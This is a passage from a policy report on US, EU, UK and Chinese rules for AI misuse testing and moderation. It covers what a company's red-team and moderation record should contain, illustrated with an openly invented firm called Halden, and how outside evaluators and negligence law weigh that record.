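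Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But misuse generally counts as an incident only after catastrophic harm has occurred, so a company that catches a would-be bioterrorist and closes the account does not have to report it under this rule.

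Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's suspicions. An earlier version of the bill, which a California State Assembly committee analysed, would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but the final Act does not require them. The Act protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents.

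The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of this, including the definition of catastrophic risk. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it occurred. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations.

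New York's law may become stricter because it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services that can write rules. The large developers pay for this office. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that legislators removed a requirement for outside auditors, but that the department may consider further reporting duties.

### The Texas defence

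The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* has also been in force since January 1, 2026. Unlike the California and New York laws, it applies to developers and deployers of any size. It doesn't require testing, but it offers a defence to some companies that test.

The Act's main prohibitions depend on the company's intent. It bans developing or deploying AI in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, and developing or distributing a system with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse material or unlawful sexual deepfakes. An ordinary image generator has other purposes, so its developer would not normally violate the second ban when a customer misuses it.

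The defence is in section 552.105(e). A defendant "may not be found liable" if it "discovers a violation of this chapter through" any of these routes:

- feedback from a developer, a deployer or another person who believes there has been a violation;
- "testing, including adversarial testing or red-team testing";
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- "an internal review process", if the company "substantially complies" with the latest Generative AI Profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal agency, or with another recognised risk framework.

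Under the last route, following NIST's profile is a condition for relying on internal review. To have a defence, a company that follows the profile perfectly must still have discovered the violation through that review or one of the other routes.

A company also does not qualify for the defence just because its red team found nothing. If a violation comes to light in some other way, the company has to show that it learned of the violation through a listed route. A victim's complaint would probably count as feedback, but it is less clear whether a newspaper article would.

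The defence is also limited to an action "under this section", meaning a suit by the attorney general for penalties or a court order under this Act. It does not protect the company from a negligence claim, a consumer-protection suit or a prosecution under another law. Texas's biometric privacy law, for example, has separate penalties.

The wording does not specify whether the company must fix what it finds. Read literally, the defence would protect a company whose managers ignored a violation its red team had found, though a court might well reject that reading. A separate provision gives every accused company 60 days to correct a violation, document the correction and change its policies. If the company does so, the attorney general cannot sue.

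The defence probably does little to encourage testing for misuse. The attorney general cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, so a company hardly needs protection for problems it finds and fixes before release. Another clause already protects a company when "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. Red-team tests of how a system behaves also cannot show what its developer intended.

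Penalties range from $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have corrected, and from $80,000 to $200,000 for one it could not. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a "high-level description" of the company's monitoring and safeguards. The Act doesn't require companies to keep records, but a company without them would find it hard to provide this description.

### Could federal law override the states?

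On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law. An Act of Congress or a court ruling could displace one, but neither appears to have displaced these three laws by early December 2026.

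States have prepared for the possibility that federal law will override their AI rules. California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and regulators in California and New York may accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own if it is at least roughly as strict. In a signing statement, the governor of Texas told state agencies to protect their federal funding if federal law eventually bars states from enforcing AI rules.

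### Removing illegal and intimate images

The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms that host users' content to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty, which probably doesn't cover a tool that shows its pictures only to the user who asked for them. Platforms have to act only after a victim's request, so the duty does little to slow a tool that produces thousands of new images an hour.

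Federal law requires online providers that know of child sexual abuse material to report it to NCMEC and to preserve the reported material for a year. It doesn't require them to look for it, so the hash-matching and classifiers behind most of OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports go beyond the legal minimum.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires hosting services to let anyone report illegal content, to handle reports in a "timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner", and to give reasons to users whose content they restrict. The largest platforms must also assess systemic risks every year and pay for independent audits. National regulators and the Commission can impose fines of up to 6% of turnover. The law sets no fixed number of hours for removal, and a document from the Council of the European Union (2026) still quotes the Commission on the "difficulties in having such illegal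 content removed".

The EU's *Digital Omnibus* also added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban has applied since December 2, 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Abreu Advogados. AlgeriaTech reports that it covers systems built to make such images and systems sold without "reasonable safety measures" to prevent it. Euronews (2026) reported in May that the provisional deal would make developers of large models directly responsible if people used their systems to make such images.

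That would come close to a duty to test, since a company can hardly know whether its safeguards are reasonable without trying to break them. While the ban was being negotiated, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone else misuses or jailbreaks their system. A standard of reasonable measures would largely protect such providers, but regulators still have to decide how easily a jailbreak can succeed before the measures no longer count as reasonable.

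The UK's Online Safety Act applies to search engines and to services where users can encounter other users' content. The companies that run them must assess the risk of illegal content, keep a written record of the assessment and take illegal content down swiftly once they know of it. Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Because the Act applies to these kinds of service, Ofcom could investigate X over Grok's images while deciding that xAI was outside its jurisdiction.

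### China's numerical tests

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. A provider that finds illegal content must stop generating it, remove it, adjust the model and report to the authorities. If a user breaks the law using the service, the provider must warn the user or restrict or end their access, keep records and report the case. Providers whose services could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The Cyberspace Administration of China leads enforcement.

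TC260-003, a technical document from 2024, sets pass marks for the assessment. A company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Its staff draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. In separate tests of at least 300 questions each, the model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025.

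These figures make compliance easy to check, and needless refusals count as failures. But much of the forbidden content is political, so a pass is weak evidence that a model will refuse to help with fraud or weapons. The pass mark also allows 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000. Because the test uses a fixed bank of questions, a model could pass even if a skilled attacker could get around its safeguards within an hour.

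### NIST's guidance

The July 2024 NIST profile that Texas refers to lists 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, including abusive images, cyberattacks and help with weapons. NIST suggests just over 200 actions for managing these risks, including red-teaming before release, monitoring afterwards and recording incidents. It also warned that existing pre-release tests might be inadequate or might not match how people use the product.

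NIST designed the profile so that companies can choose which of its 200 actions suit their product and tolerance for risk. This makes it awkward as a legal test, because a Texas court would have to decide how many of the actions, and which ones, amount to substantial compliance. Texas law refers to the latest version, so NIST can also change the condition by updating the profile, without a vote in the Texas legislature.

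NIST's draft *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, updated in a second version in January 2025, deals more directly with misuse. It advises developers to anticipate how people might misuse a model, plan for that risk, protect the model from theft and measure the risk, partly through red-teaming. They should release the model only when they have the risk under adequate control, then collect and respond to evidence of misuse and be open about what they find. The draft combines testing and moderation in one process, but it again lets developers define "adequate".

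### The OECD's six steps

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, released its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Due diligence is the continuing process by which a company finds, prevents, tracks and accounts for harm connected with its business. The guidance is voluntary and covers suppliers, developers and business users of AI. The OECD divides the process into six steps. A company that sells an image generator might apply them as follows.

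The company first writes its usage policy, decides how much risk it will tolerate and names the senior managers who answer for it. It also sets up a system for responding to incidents, so that moderators know whom to call.

**2. Identify and assess harm.** This step includes threat modelling and capability tests. The company has to consider "reasonably foreseeable improper use or misuse" and rank harms by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can undo it. The OECD's examples of grave harm include explicit images made to harass or blackmail someone, so a company that follows this method would have to consider more than weapons.

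The company also assesses whether it causes the harm, contributes to it, or is only linked to it through a customer or supplier. In an OECD example, a company that sells software for monitoring workers contributes to abuse if the product lacks safeguards and the buyer has a record of breaking up unions. If a university buys the same software for a study and then secretly monitors its own staff, the seller has not substantially facilitated the abuse, because it had little reason to expect such use. By the same reasoning, an image-generation company probably contributes to the harm if it does nothing to block simple requests to undress people, but probably does not if an expert gets past its strong safeguards.

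**3. Stop, prevent and reduce harm.** The OECD puts red-teaming in this step, "where commensurate with the risk", although much of a red team's work is identifying harm. Most moderation also belongs here, including output filters, limits on how much a user can generate, identity checks and refusing service to risky customers. The company should consider releasing the tool gradually and supporting outside researchers. If severe harm is occurring, it should withdraw the tool until it can manage the risk.

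The company tracks results by documenting its tests and measurements and looking for risks it missed. Moderation records matter most here because they show whether the safeguards work on real users and what the next red team should try.

**5. Communicate.** The company publishes information about its risks and safeguards, including details of its red-teaming and of attempts to get around its safeguards. A footnote allows it to withhold most information that might harm its competitive position, so it could leave out a lot.

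**6. Provide a remedy.** A company that caused or contributed to harm should try to restore the victim to their earlier situation, for example through compensation, an apology or changes to the product. Testing and moderation don't repair harm that has already happened, so a company could do both very well and still neglect this step.

OECD Watch, a network of civil-society groups that lobbied for a stronger text, was disappointed with the guidance. It objects that the guidance doesn't set out the wide range of harms AI can do to people and the environment, doesn't identify governments as users and possible misusers of AI, and only implies that other standards neglect victims. Even so, it considers the guidance a useful resource and values its emphasis on consulting the people AI affects.

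The first complaint has some merit, because a company with no human-rights staff would learn little from such a short list of examples. The second is partly a matter of emphasis. The guidance mentions "public and private malign actors" and warns companies against helping to repress peaceful protest, but it doesn't make governments a central concern.

The main argument for the guidance is that it covers what other frameworks leave out, and the OECD's own summary cites remedies and the involvement of affected people. The guidance also matches its provisions, step by step, to those of other frameworks, including the EU AI Act and NIST's framework, so a company operating in many countries can use one process for all of them. Australia's contact point for the OECD's business standards calls it the most comprehensive guidance available on managing AI risk (AusNCP, *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for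 Responsible AI*, 2026). Such contact points hear complaints against companies but cannot impose fines. The OECD describes due diligence as "not a standard of perfection, but a standard of improvement", which is realistic but makes it hard to show that any company has fallen short.

### How much testing is enough?

Apart from China's pass marks and the EU Code's 20 business days, these instruments rarely set numerical requirements for testing. They use phrases such as "state of the art", "reasonable" and "commensurate with the risk". None of them specifies how skilled the attackers should be, how many hours they should spend, or what result should stop a release.

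A fixed testing requirement would soon be out of date, and companies would train their models to pass it. A photo editor and a model that can design viruses need very different tests. But when the developer also chooses its own standard, outsiders can check only whether it met that standard, not whether the standard was strict enough.

A law could avoid some of these problems without setting a universal pass mark. It could require every company to decide in advance what result would delay a release, to give outside testers a minimum amount of time, and to test again after major changes. The EU Code comes closest to requiring this, but only for the largest models.

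The rules on moderation are even vaguer. None of these laws or standards specifies what share of misuse a monitor should catch, how many innocent users it may flag, or how often a company should check a sample of unflagged conversations.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Testing | Monitoring and records | Enforcer | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk | Adversarial testing; outside evaluators under the Code | Incident tracking and reports | AI Office | In force; Code voluntary |
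| EU ban on AI-made intimate images and CSAM | Providers and deployers | None prescribed; "reasonable safety measures" reported | None prescribed | National authorities, AI Office | Applies since December 2 |
| EU Digital Services Act | Hosting services and platforms | Yearly risk assessment for the largest | Handling of reports; published data | National regulators, Commission | In force |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | The developer's own published framework | Incident reports within 15 days | Attorney general | In force |
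| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, mostly large ones | The developer's own published framework | Incident reports within 72 hours | Attorney general, new state office | Starts January 1, 2027 |
| Texas AI Act | Developers and deployers | None required; a defence for violations found by testing | Descriptions on demand | Attorney general | In force |
| US Take It Down Act | Platforms with users' content | None | Removal within 48 hours of a request | Federal Trade Commission | In force |
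| UK Online Safety Act | User-to-user and search services | Written risk assessment | Swift removal | Ofcom | In force |
| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services | Security assessment with numerical pass marks | Removal, user sanctions, records and reports | Cyberspace Administration and others | In force |
| NIST profile and misuse guidance | Nobody | Red-teaming suggested | Monitoring and incident records suggested | None | Voluntary; misuse guidance issued as a draft |
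| OECD guidance | Nobody | Red-teaming in proportion to risk | Tracking, publication and remedy | None; contact points hear complaints | Voluntary |

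## What should a company's record of testing and moderation contain?

The record should let someone who was not there work out what the company knew about a misuse, when it learned this and what it did. Entries written at the time are the best evidence because the writers did not yet know how things would turn out. The company should date and sign each entry, and correct mistakes by adding a new entry instead of changing the old one.

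The example of Halden, a company invented along with its figures, shows how the entries fit together. Halden's image tool edits photographs that users upload.

### The record before release

On March 2, before anyone attacks the tool, Halden's safety team writes a threat model. The team worries most that someone with no technical skill will upload a photograph of a classmate or former partner and ask the tool to undress them. The team also sets a pass mark. Plain requests must fail every time in at least 300 attempts, and disguised requests may work no more than 2% of the time. If Halden wrote all this after the test, it could choose a threat and a pass mark to suit the results.

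The next entry in the record is the scope of the testing. Halden tests only in English and Spanish, and only on photographs of consenting adults. Testing on photographs of children could be a crime, so Halden sets the tool to refuse any change to the clothing of a person who looks under 18, and records that nobody has tested whether this rule can be bypassed. A record should list such exclusions, though companies may be tempted to leave them out, because otherwise a reader can't tell attacks that failed from attacks that nobody tried.

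Feffer and colleagues suggest asking what incentives testers have and whether their resources resemble a real attacker's. Halden uses six testers, four employees and two from an outside firm. Halden states in the record that the firm's fee does not depend on what it finds, but that the firm may want Halden's next contract. The testers spend 160 hours on the first round and can see which filter stopped each attempt. That is a generous amount of time for this misuse, since most users would give up after a few tries, but it would be very little for a model that might help with weapons.

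The testers attack build 3.0-b2 while it is running version 14 of the prompt filter and version 9 of the image filter. The record needs all three version numbers because the results might no longer apply if the build or either filter changes. The first round shows that the tool will make images of people with their clothes removed. Halden rates the severity of the plain requests that worked as critical, since anyone could think of them, and that of the disguised requests that worked as high.

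| Invented results | First test, March | Retest in April, old requests | Retest in April, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests that worked | 18 of 200 | 0 of 200 | 0 of 300 |
| Disguised requests that worked | 74 of 200 | 2 of 200 | 5 of 300 |
| Legitimate edits refused | 20 of 1,000 | – | 60 of 1,000 |

Between the two tests, Halden trains the model to refuse such requests and adds a check that blocks any edited picture that shows much more of the person's body than the original does. Testers who have not seen these fixes write the new requests for the retest.

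The tool passes, but its true failure rate on disguised requests could be above the limit. None of the 300 plain requests succeeded, though the true rate could still be about 1%. Five of the 300 disguised requests succeeded, which is 1.7% and just inside the limit, but the true rate could plausibly be nearly 4%. The record should give these ranges, along with the rise in needless refusals from 2% to 6%, so that the managers know what they are approving.

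On April 20 the heads of product and safety sign off on the release of the retested build. For the first month, only 5% of users can use the feature that changes people's clothing, and staff can switch it off immediately. The managers accept two risks in writing: some disguised requests will work, and nobody has tested the build in other languages. The head of safety wanted a test in Portuguese because the tool has many users in Brazil and Portugal. The head of product refused because it would have delayed the launch by two weeks. The record includes this disagreement, which a summary written later would probably leave out.

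### The record after release

Halden's moderation record begins with every version of its usage policy and the dates on which each applied, because it can't fairly punish a user under a rule it wrote afterwards. Halden also keeps a dated record of its filter settings. The image filter scores each picture from 0 to 1 and, at launch, blocks anything above 0.8. On a staff-labelled sample, this setting blocks 94% of forbidden pictures and 0.4% of permitted ones. Halden repeats the measurement every month because users' requests change.

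The first month goes well, and on May 20 Halden opens the feature to everyone. The log for June then reads as follows.

| Date | Entry in Halden's invented log |
|---|---|
| June 3 | After complaints from clothing shops, a product manager raises the blocking threshold from 0.8 to 0.9. Nobody reruns the tests. |
| June 9, 14:10 | A woman in Lisbon reports a picture that shows her in underwear. |
| June 9, 16:40 | A reviewer confirms that the tool made it. The request was in Portuguese slang, which the prompt filter missed. The picture scored 0.86. |
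| June 9, 18:05 | The head of safety switches off clothing edits for all users. |
| June 10 | A search finds 1,340 similar pictures from 212 accounts since June 3. Halden closes 31 accounts that targeted several people and warns the other 181. |
| June 11 | Reviewers report one user to the police for threatening to send a picture to the victim's employer. They do not report the others, because they find no threats and no sign that the people pictured are minors. |
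| June 12 | The threshold goes back to 0.8. Halden tells the woman what happened and begins retraining the prompt filter. |
| June 17 | One closed account belongs to a photographer whose models had consented. Halden reopens it on appeal. |
| June 22 | Native speakers try 300 disguised requests in Portuguese, and three work. |
| June 24 | Both managers sign the return of the feature. From now on, nobody may change a threshold without rerunning the tests. |

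An outsider could tell from this log that the original threshold would have blocked the picture, which scored 0.86, so the immediate cause was the change on June 3. Nobody could have established that if Halden had kept only its current settings. Halden switched the feature off three hours and 55 minutes after the report, and the report spent two and a half of those hours waiting for a reviewer. That wait is probably the easiest part to shorten.

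The June 11 entry explains why Halden made one report and not others. Companies most need a record of their reasons when they decide not to act. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, people wanted to know what OpenAI's reviewers had recommended eight months earlier, but outsiders had to rely on leaks and allegations.

The two parts of the record together also make Halden look worse than either would alone. The log shows a quick response to an unexpected problem, but the release decision shows that the head of safety had asked for the test that might have prevented it.

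### What companies publish

Most outsiders never see a company's internal record. They see one or more public documents drawn from it.

| Public form | What it covers | Main weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Tests and safeguards for one model, usually at launch | It goes out of date when the safeguards change |
| Risk report | The company's risks across several models up to a certain date | Readers often can't see the evidence behind its judgments |
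| Safety case | An argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use | One wrong assumption can defeat the whole argument |
| Transparency report | Counts of bans, appeals and reports to authorities | It can't count the misuse that nobody noticed |
| Incident notice | One event, its cause and the response | The company often chooses which events to disclose |

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra does fairly well on the questions that Feffer and colleagues propose. It describes the attackers OpenAI has in mind and the outside firms that tested the model, and it estimates the computing time for part of the automated testing. It also makes clear that its refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks does not include the effect of the classifiers, and it shows some of the ways the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

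Feffer and colleagues also ask whether someone else could reproduce the exercise, and the card is much weaker on this question. The detailed biological scenarios are private, and readers can't inspect any lesser jailbreaks to check whether OpenAI rated their severity correctly. OpenAI's aim of making universal jailbreaks slow and laborious to find is too vague for anyone to judge whether the model met it. The UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests are a useful outside check on what the model can do, but not on its safeguards.

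Risk reports can reveal failures that no outsider would find. The one Anthropic published in August 2026 goes through the company's risks by type and threat model and covers events up to July 15, according to thezvi's commentary, *Anthropic Risk Report*. It disclosed the failure described in The Next Web's headline, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic withheld another incident, even though Claude, which had read the account, called it important and thought the company could publish it in some form.

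The same article shows why a record should include old versions of a company's standards. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" dangerous people, but now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic accepts that its models may give such people significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Someone who saw only the current wording would not know that the models might have met the old one.

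A safety case makes it easier to notice when a change matters. In its safety case, Halden might claim that an unskilled user will almost never get the tool to undress a real person, and cite the April retest as evidence. It would then have to list the assumption that the filter still blocks at 0.8. A manager who wanted to raise the threshold in June could have seen that the argument depended on keeping it at 0.8.

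Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that companies are ready for this kind of argument. Cotra, who worked on the Hugging Face break-in investigation run by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, thinks companies' claims about losing control of AI are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Companies therefore first need to publish much more evidence. Claims about misuse are somewhat easier to check, since testers can at least count how often a model gives help it should refuse.

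### Outside verification

Outside reviewers who have access to non-public material sometimes find mistakes in a company's public reports. METR (2026) used such material to review part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that Anthropic's summary of an internal survey had counted one missing answer as a negative answer. METR judged the report's evidence inadequate. It agreed with the report's conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from the company's models automating research, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since.

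Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a closer arrangement with METR on October 15. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. METR may publish its findings and Anthropic can't veto them, but Anthropic can require redactions within predefined categories and decides what falls into them. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) gives customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture as examples. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted.

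Redactions can still remove a great deal. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. This right was far broader than the October categories, perhaps because the work had started in August. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR (2025) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, however, and found the redactions justified on balance.

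Anthropic can also affect what METR can examine. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

METR's finances support its independence from Anthropic. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR for the work and that METR refuses donations from AI companies and their employees. Anthropic did give METR free use of its models for the assessment. Accenture, a consulting firm that will red-team Anthropic's newest models and test their safeguards, has much stronger financial ties to the company. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly and that Accenture already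 runs the largest deployment of Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or a government, but neither source exists yet.

METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It accepted that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

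*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to act as a check on it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. One member of the assessment team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Gyges's most serious objection seems to be that Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank can't send its examiners away. METR has noted that criticising redactions could affect its future access.

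METR therefore forms its own judgment but depends on Anthropic for access. Its agreement is good evidence that competent outsiders closely examined what Anthropic showed them and found the conclusion sound, but weak evidence about anything Anthropic did not show them. These assessments also deal mostly with risks such as automated research, so they would not help a company prove that it handles fraud or sexual deepfakes well.

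Someone verifying Halden's record would need to do more than read it. They could compare 50 random entries with the system's own logs, rerun some of the April attacks on the stored build, and look for threshold changes missing from the record. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's chief policy officer, has warned that inconsistent methods make evaluators' results hard to compare, and that reproducing a test may require access to the model's weights. Publishing the methods would help. Cotra points out that if evaluators announce only a verdict, nobody can tell a careful evaluator from one that is too friendly to the company.

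### What should stay confidential

Some of the record would help attackers. Halden should not publish the exact wording and settings of its filters, or the seven disguised requests that worked in April, at least until it has blocked those requests. It should also keep victims' photographs and reviewers' names private. It can safely publish the number of testers, their hours, the versions they attacked and how many attempts worked. Feffer and colleagues ask companies to justify withholding or delaying any detail. A delay is often enough, because a jailbreak is no longer useful to attackers once every model in use resists it.

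The record is also more useful if it states whether any redacted information was important to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens by stating that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers then know how much of the argument rests on evidence that only METR has seen.

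Secrecy meant to protect a company from competitors is harder to justify than secrecy meant to stop attackers. Anthropic said its redactions in the November assessment removed information that could accelerate other AI developers. A committee of the British House of Commons asked for the full version. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on December 4, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day in a letter with the same title, accepting that there was a case against publishing commercial secrets but asking for a confidential copy by December 11.

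Byrne's distinction is a good one. A competitor learns nothing from a document that only a committee or a regulator reads, so commercial sensitivity alone is a weak reason to withhold it. A better reason for caution is that every extra copy needs protection. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. An inspector could read the most dangerous material, such as detailed weapons scenarios, on the company's premises without taking a copy.

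### How long to keep user data

No single retention period suits the whole record. A company needs old conversations to investigate misuse, but keeping them puts users' privacy at risk because hackers may steal them or a court may order their release, as one did with the Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations. EU data-protection law also forbids companies from keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires.

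How long a company keeps ordinary conversations should depend on how long it usually takes to discover misuse. Halden deletes them after 30 days. In June the misuse went on for six days before anyone noticed, so if Halden had deleted everything after three days, it would have lost about half the pictures and perhaps some of the accounts. If its incidents are nearly always discovered within two weeks, 30 days is enough, and a year would be hard to justify.

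A company should keep conversations that led to a ban at least until the user can no longer appeal, and longer if the police or a court may need them. Once nobody needs the woman's picture as evidence, Halden can delete it and keep only a written description and a hash to block new uploads. But a US provider that reports child sexual abuse material must keep it for a year.

Test results, threshold changes and release decisions contain little personal data, so a company can keep them while the model is in use and for several years afterwards. But Halden should delete the testers' photographs when the volunteers' consent runs out. It should record the date of each deletion and the rule it followed, so that someone who later finds a gap can tell routine deletion from an attempt to hide something.

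## How do courts and regulators weigh that record?

In a lawsuit over misuse of an AI tool, the company's record can help the defense by showing that the company took care, or help the plaintiff by showing that it knew of a danger and went ahead anyway. An injured person will usually sue for negligence. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only kind of injury liability that clearly covers AI developers under existing US law. State attorneys general mostly use consumer-protection laws instead and compare the record with what the company told the public.

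### What a victim has to prove

Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to prove that duty, breach, causation and harm are each more likely than not. Suppose the woman in Lisbon could sue in an American court against Halden, the fictional company whose tool altered a picture of her to make her appear naked.

She would first argue that Halden owed her a duty of reasonable care. Choi (2024) explains in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that courts now define this duty broadly, as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks to others. But courts usually don't require a defendant to stop a third party from doing harm unless the defendant has custody of that person or has actively increased the danger. Halden would argue that the harm came from the user who typed the request. The woman would reply that Halden's own tool made the picture,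 and her argument seems stronger. It is harder to make against a company that only knew about a dangerous user, and OpenAI denies that it had a duty to warn the police before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Courts sometimes also refuse to recognise a duty because it would make ordinary business too risky. For example, they have ruled that car dealers need not check whether their customers have driving licences. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, reports that some people in the AI industry want developers to have no liability for misuse of their models. He rejects that view but accepts that courts may have to limit the duty.

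Breach means Halden did less than a reasonably careful company would have. The woman's best evidence is the log entry for June 3, when Halden raised its blocking threshold without rerunning the tests.

She must then show that this carelessness caused the harm. This is easy for the threshold, because the old setting would have blocked her picture. If she blames the missing Portuguese test instead, she has to show that testers would probably have tried the slang the user typed, and that Halden would have fixed the problem. Ramakrishnan discusses this difficulty for AI lawsuits in general, where a victim must show that the harm resulted from the company's inadequate testing as well as from its model.

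A court can also reject the claim if the harm was too remote or unforeseeable, as it sometimes is when a third party acted deliberately. But Choi points out that courts have sometimes treated people who hijack a system as a foreseeable danger. Halden would struggle to argue that this user was unforeseeable, because its own threat model described this kind of misuse. A developer has a stronger argument if somebody else retrained its model and substantially changed how the model behaves.

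Finally, she must have suffered a kind of harm that negligence law recognises. Physical injury and property damage qualify, but distress alone often doesn't, and courts often reject claims for purely financial loss. Negligence law is therefore weakest against fraud and sexual deepfakes, two of the most common kinds of misuse. A victim may have other claims, such as invasion of privacy, but those have their own requirements.

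### Comparing the cost of care with the harm it prevents

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test of reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand decided whether the owner should have kept someone aboard by comparing the burden of the precaution, *B*, with the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Omitting a precaution is careless if *B* is less than *PL*.

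Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so it is useful to compare a precaution's cost with the expected harm it prevents. Suppose $2 million of testing would cut the chance of a $500 million harm by one percentage point. The testing would prevent $5 million of expected harm (0.01 × $500 million), so a company that skipped it would be careless. The testing would be worth its cost if it cut the chance by more than 0.4 percentage points.

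The same calculation can show when to stop testing. If another $2 million of testing would cut the chance of harm by only 0.2 percentage points, it would prevent $1 million of expected harm, and the company could reasonably skip it.

Nobody knows these probabilities well, partly because a red team can't tell how many people will try an attack. If experts think the testing would cut the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 2 percentage points, the benefit is between $0.5 million and $10 million, and the formula doesn't settle whether the company should have paid for the testing. The formula is much more useful when the precaution is very cheap, as an hour of testing would have been for Grok's image editing.

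The burden also includes needless refusals and lost privacy, so a company that wants to defend looser moderation should have measured those costs beforehand.

Jurors don't usually do this arithmetic. California's standard instruction tells them to decide how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the same situation. They also know that the harm happened, which can make it look more likely than it did at the time. A dated record of the company's estimate and the reasons for it is probably its best protection against this hindsight.

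### Industry custom and the Minimal Standard

A company may defend its testing by showing that its competitors did no more. Courts treat industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as proof. It counts as evidence because precautions that a whole industry rejects may be impractical or too expensive.

The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed forecasts that would have persuaded a careful captain to take shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, although radios were cheap, available and plainly useful. Hand, who also wrote this decision, held the owner responsible anyway, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

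Choi applies the rule to AI. Following industry standards doesn't excuse a developer if the whole industry takes too little care, but a reasonable developer doesn't have to adopt research that few people have yet put into practice.

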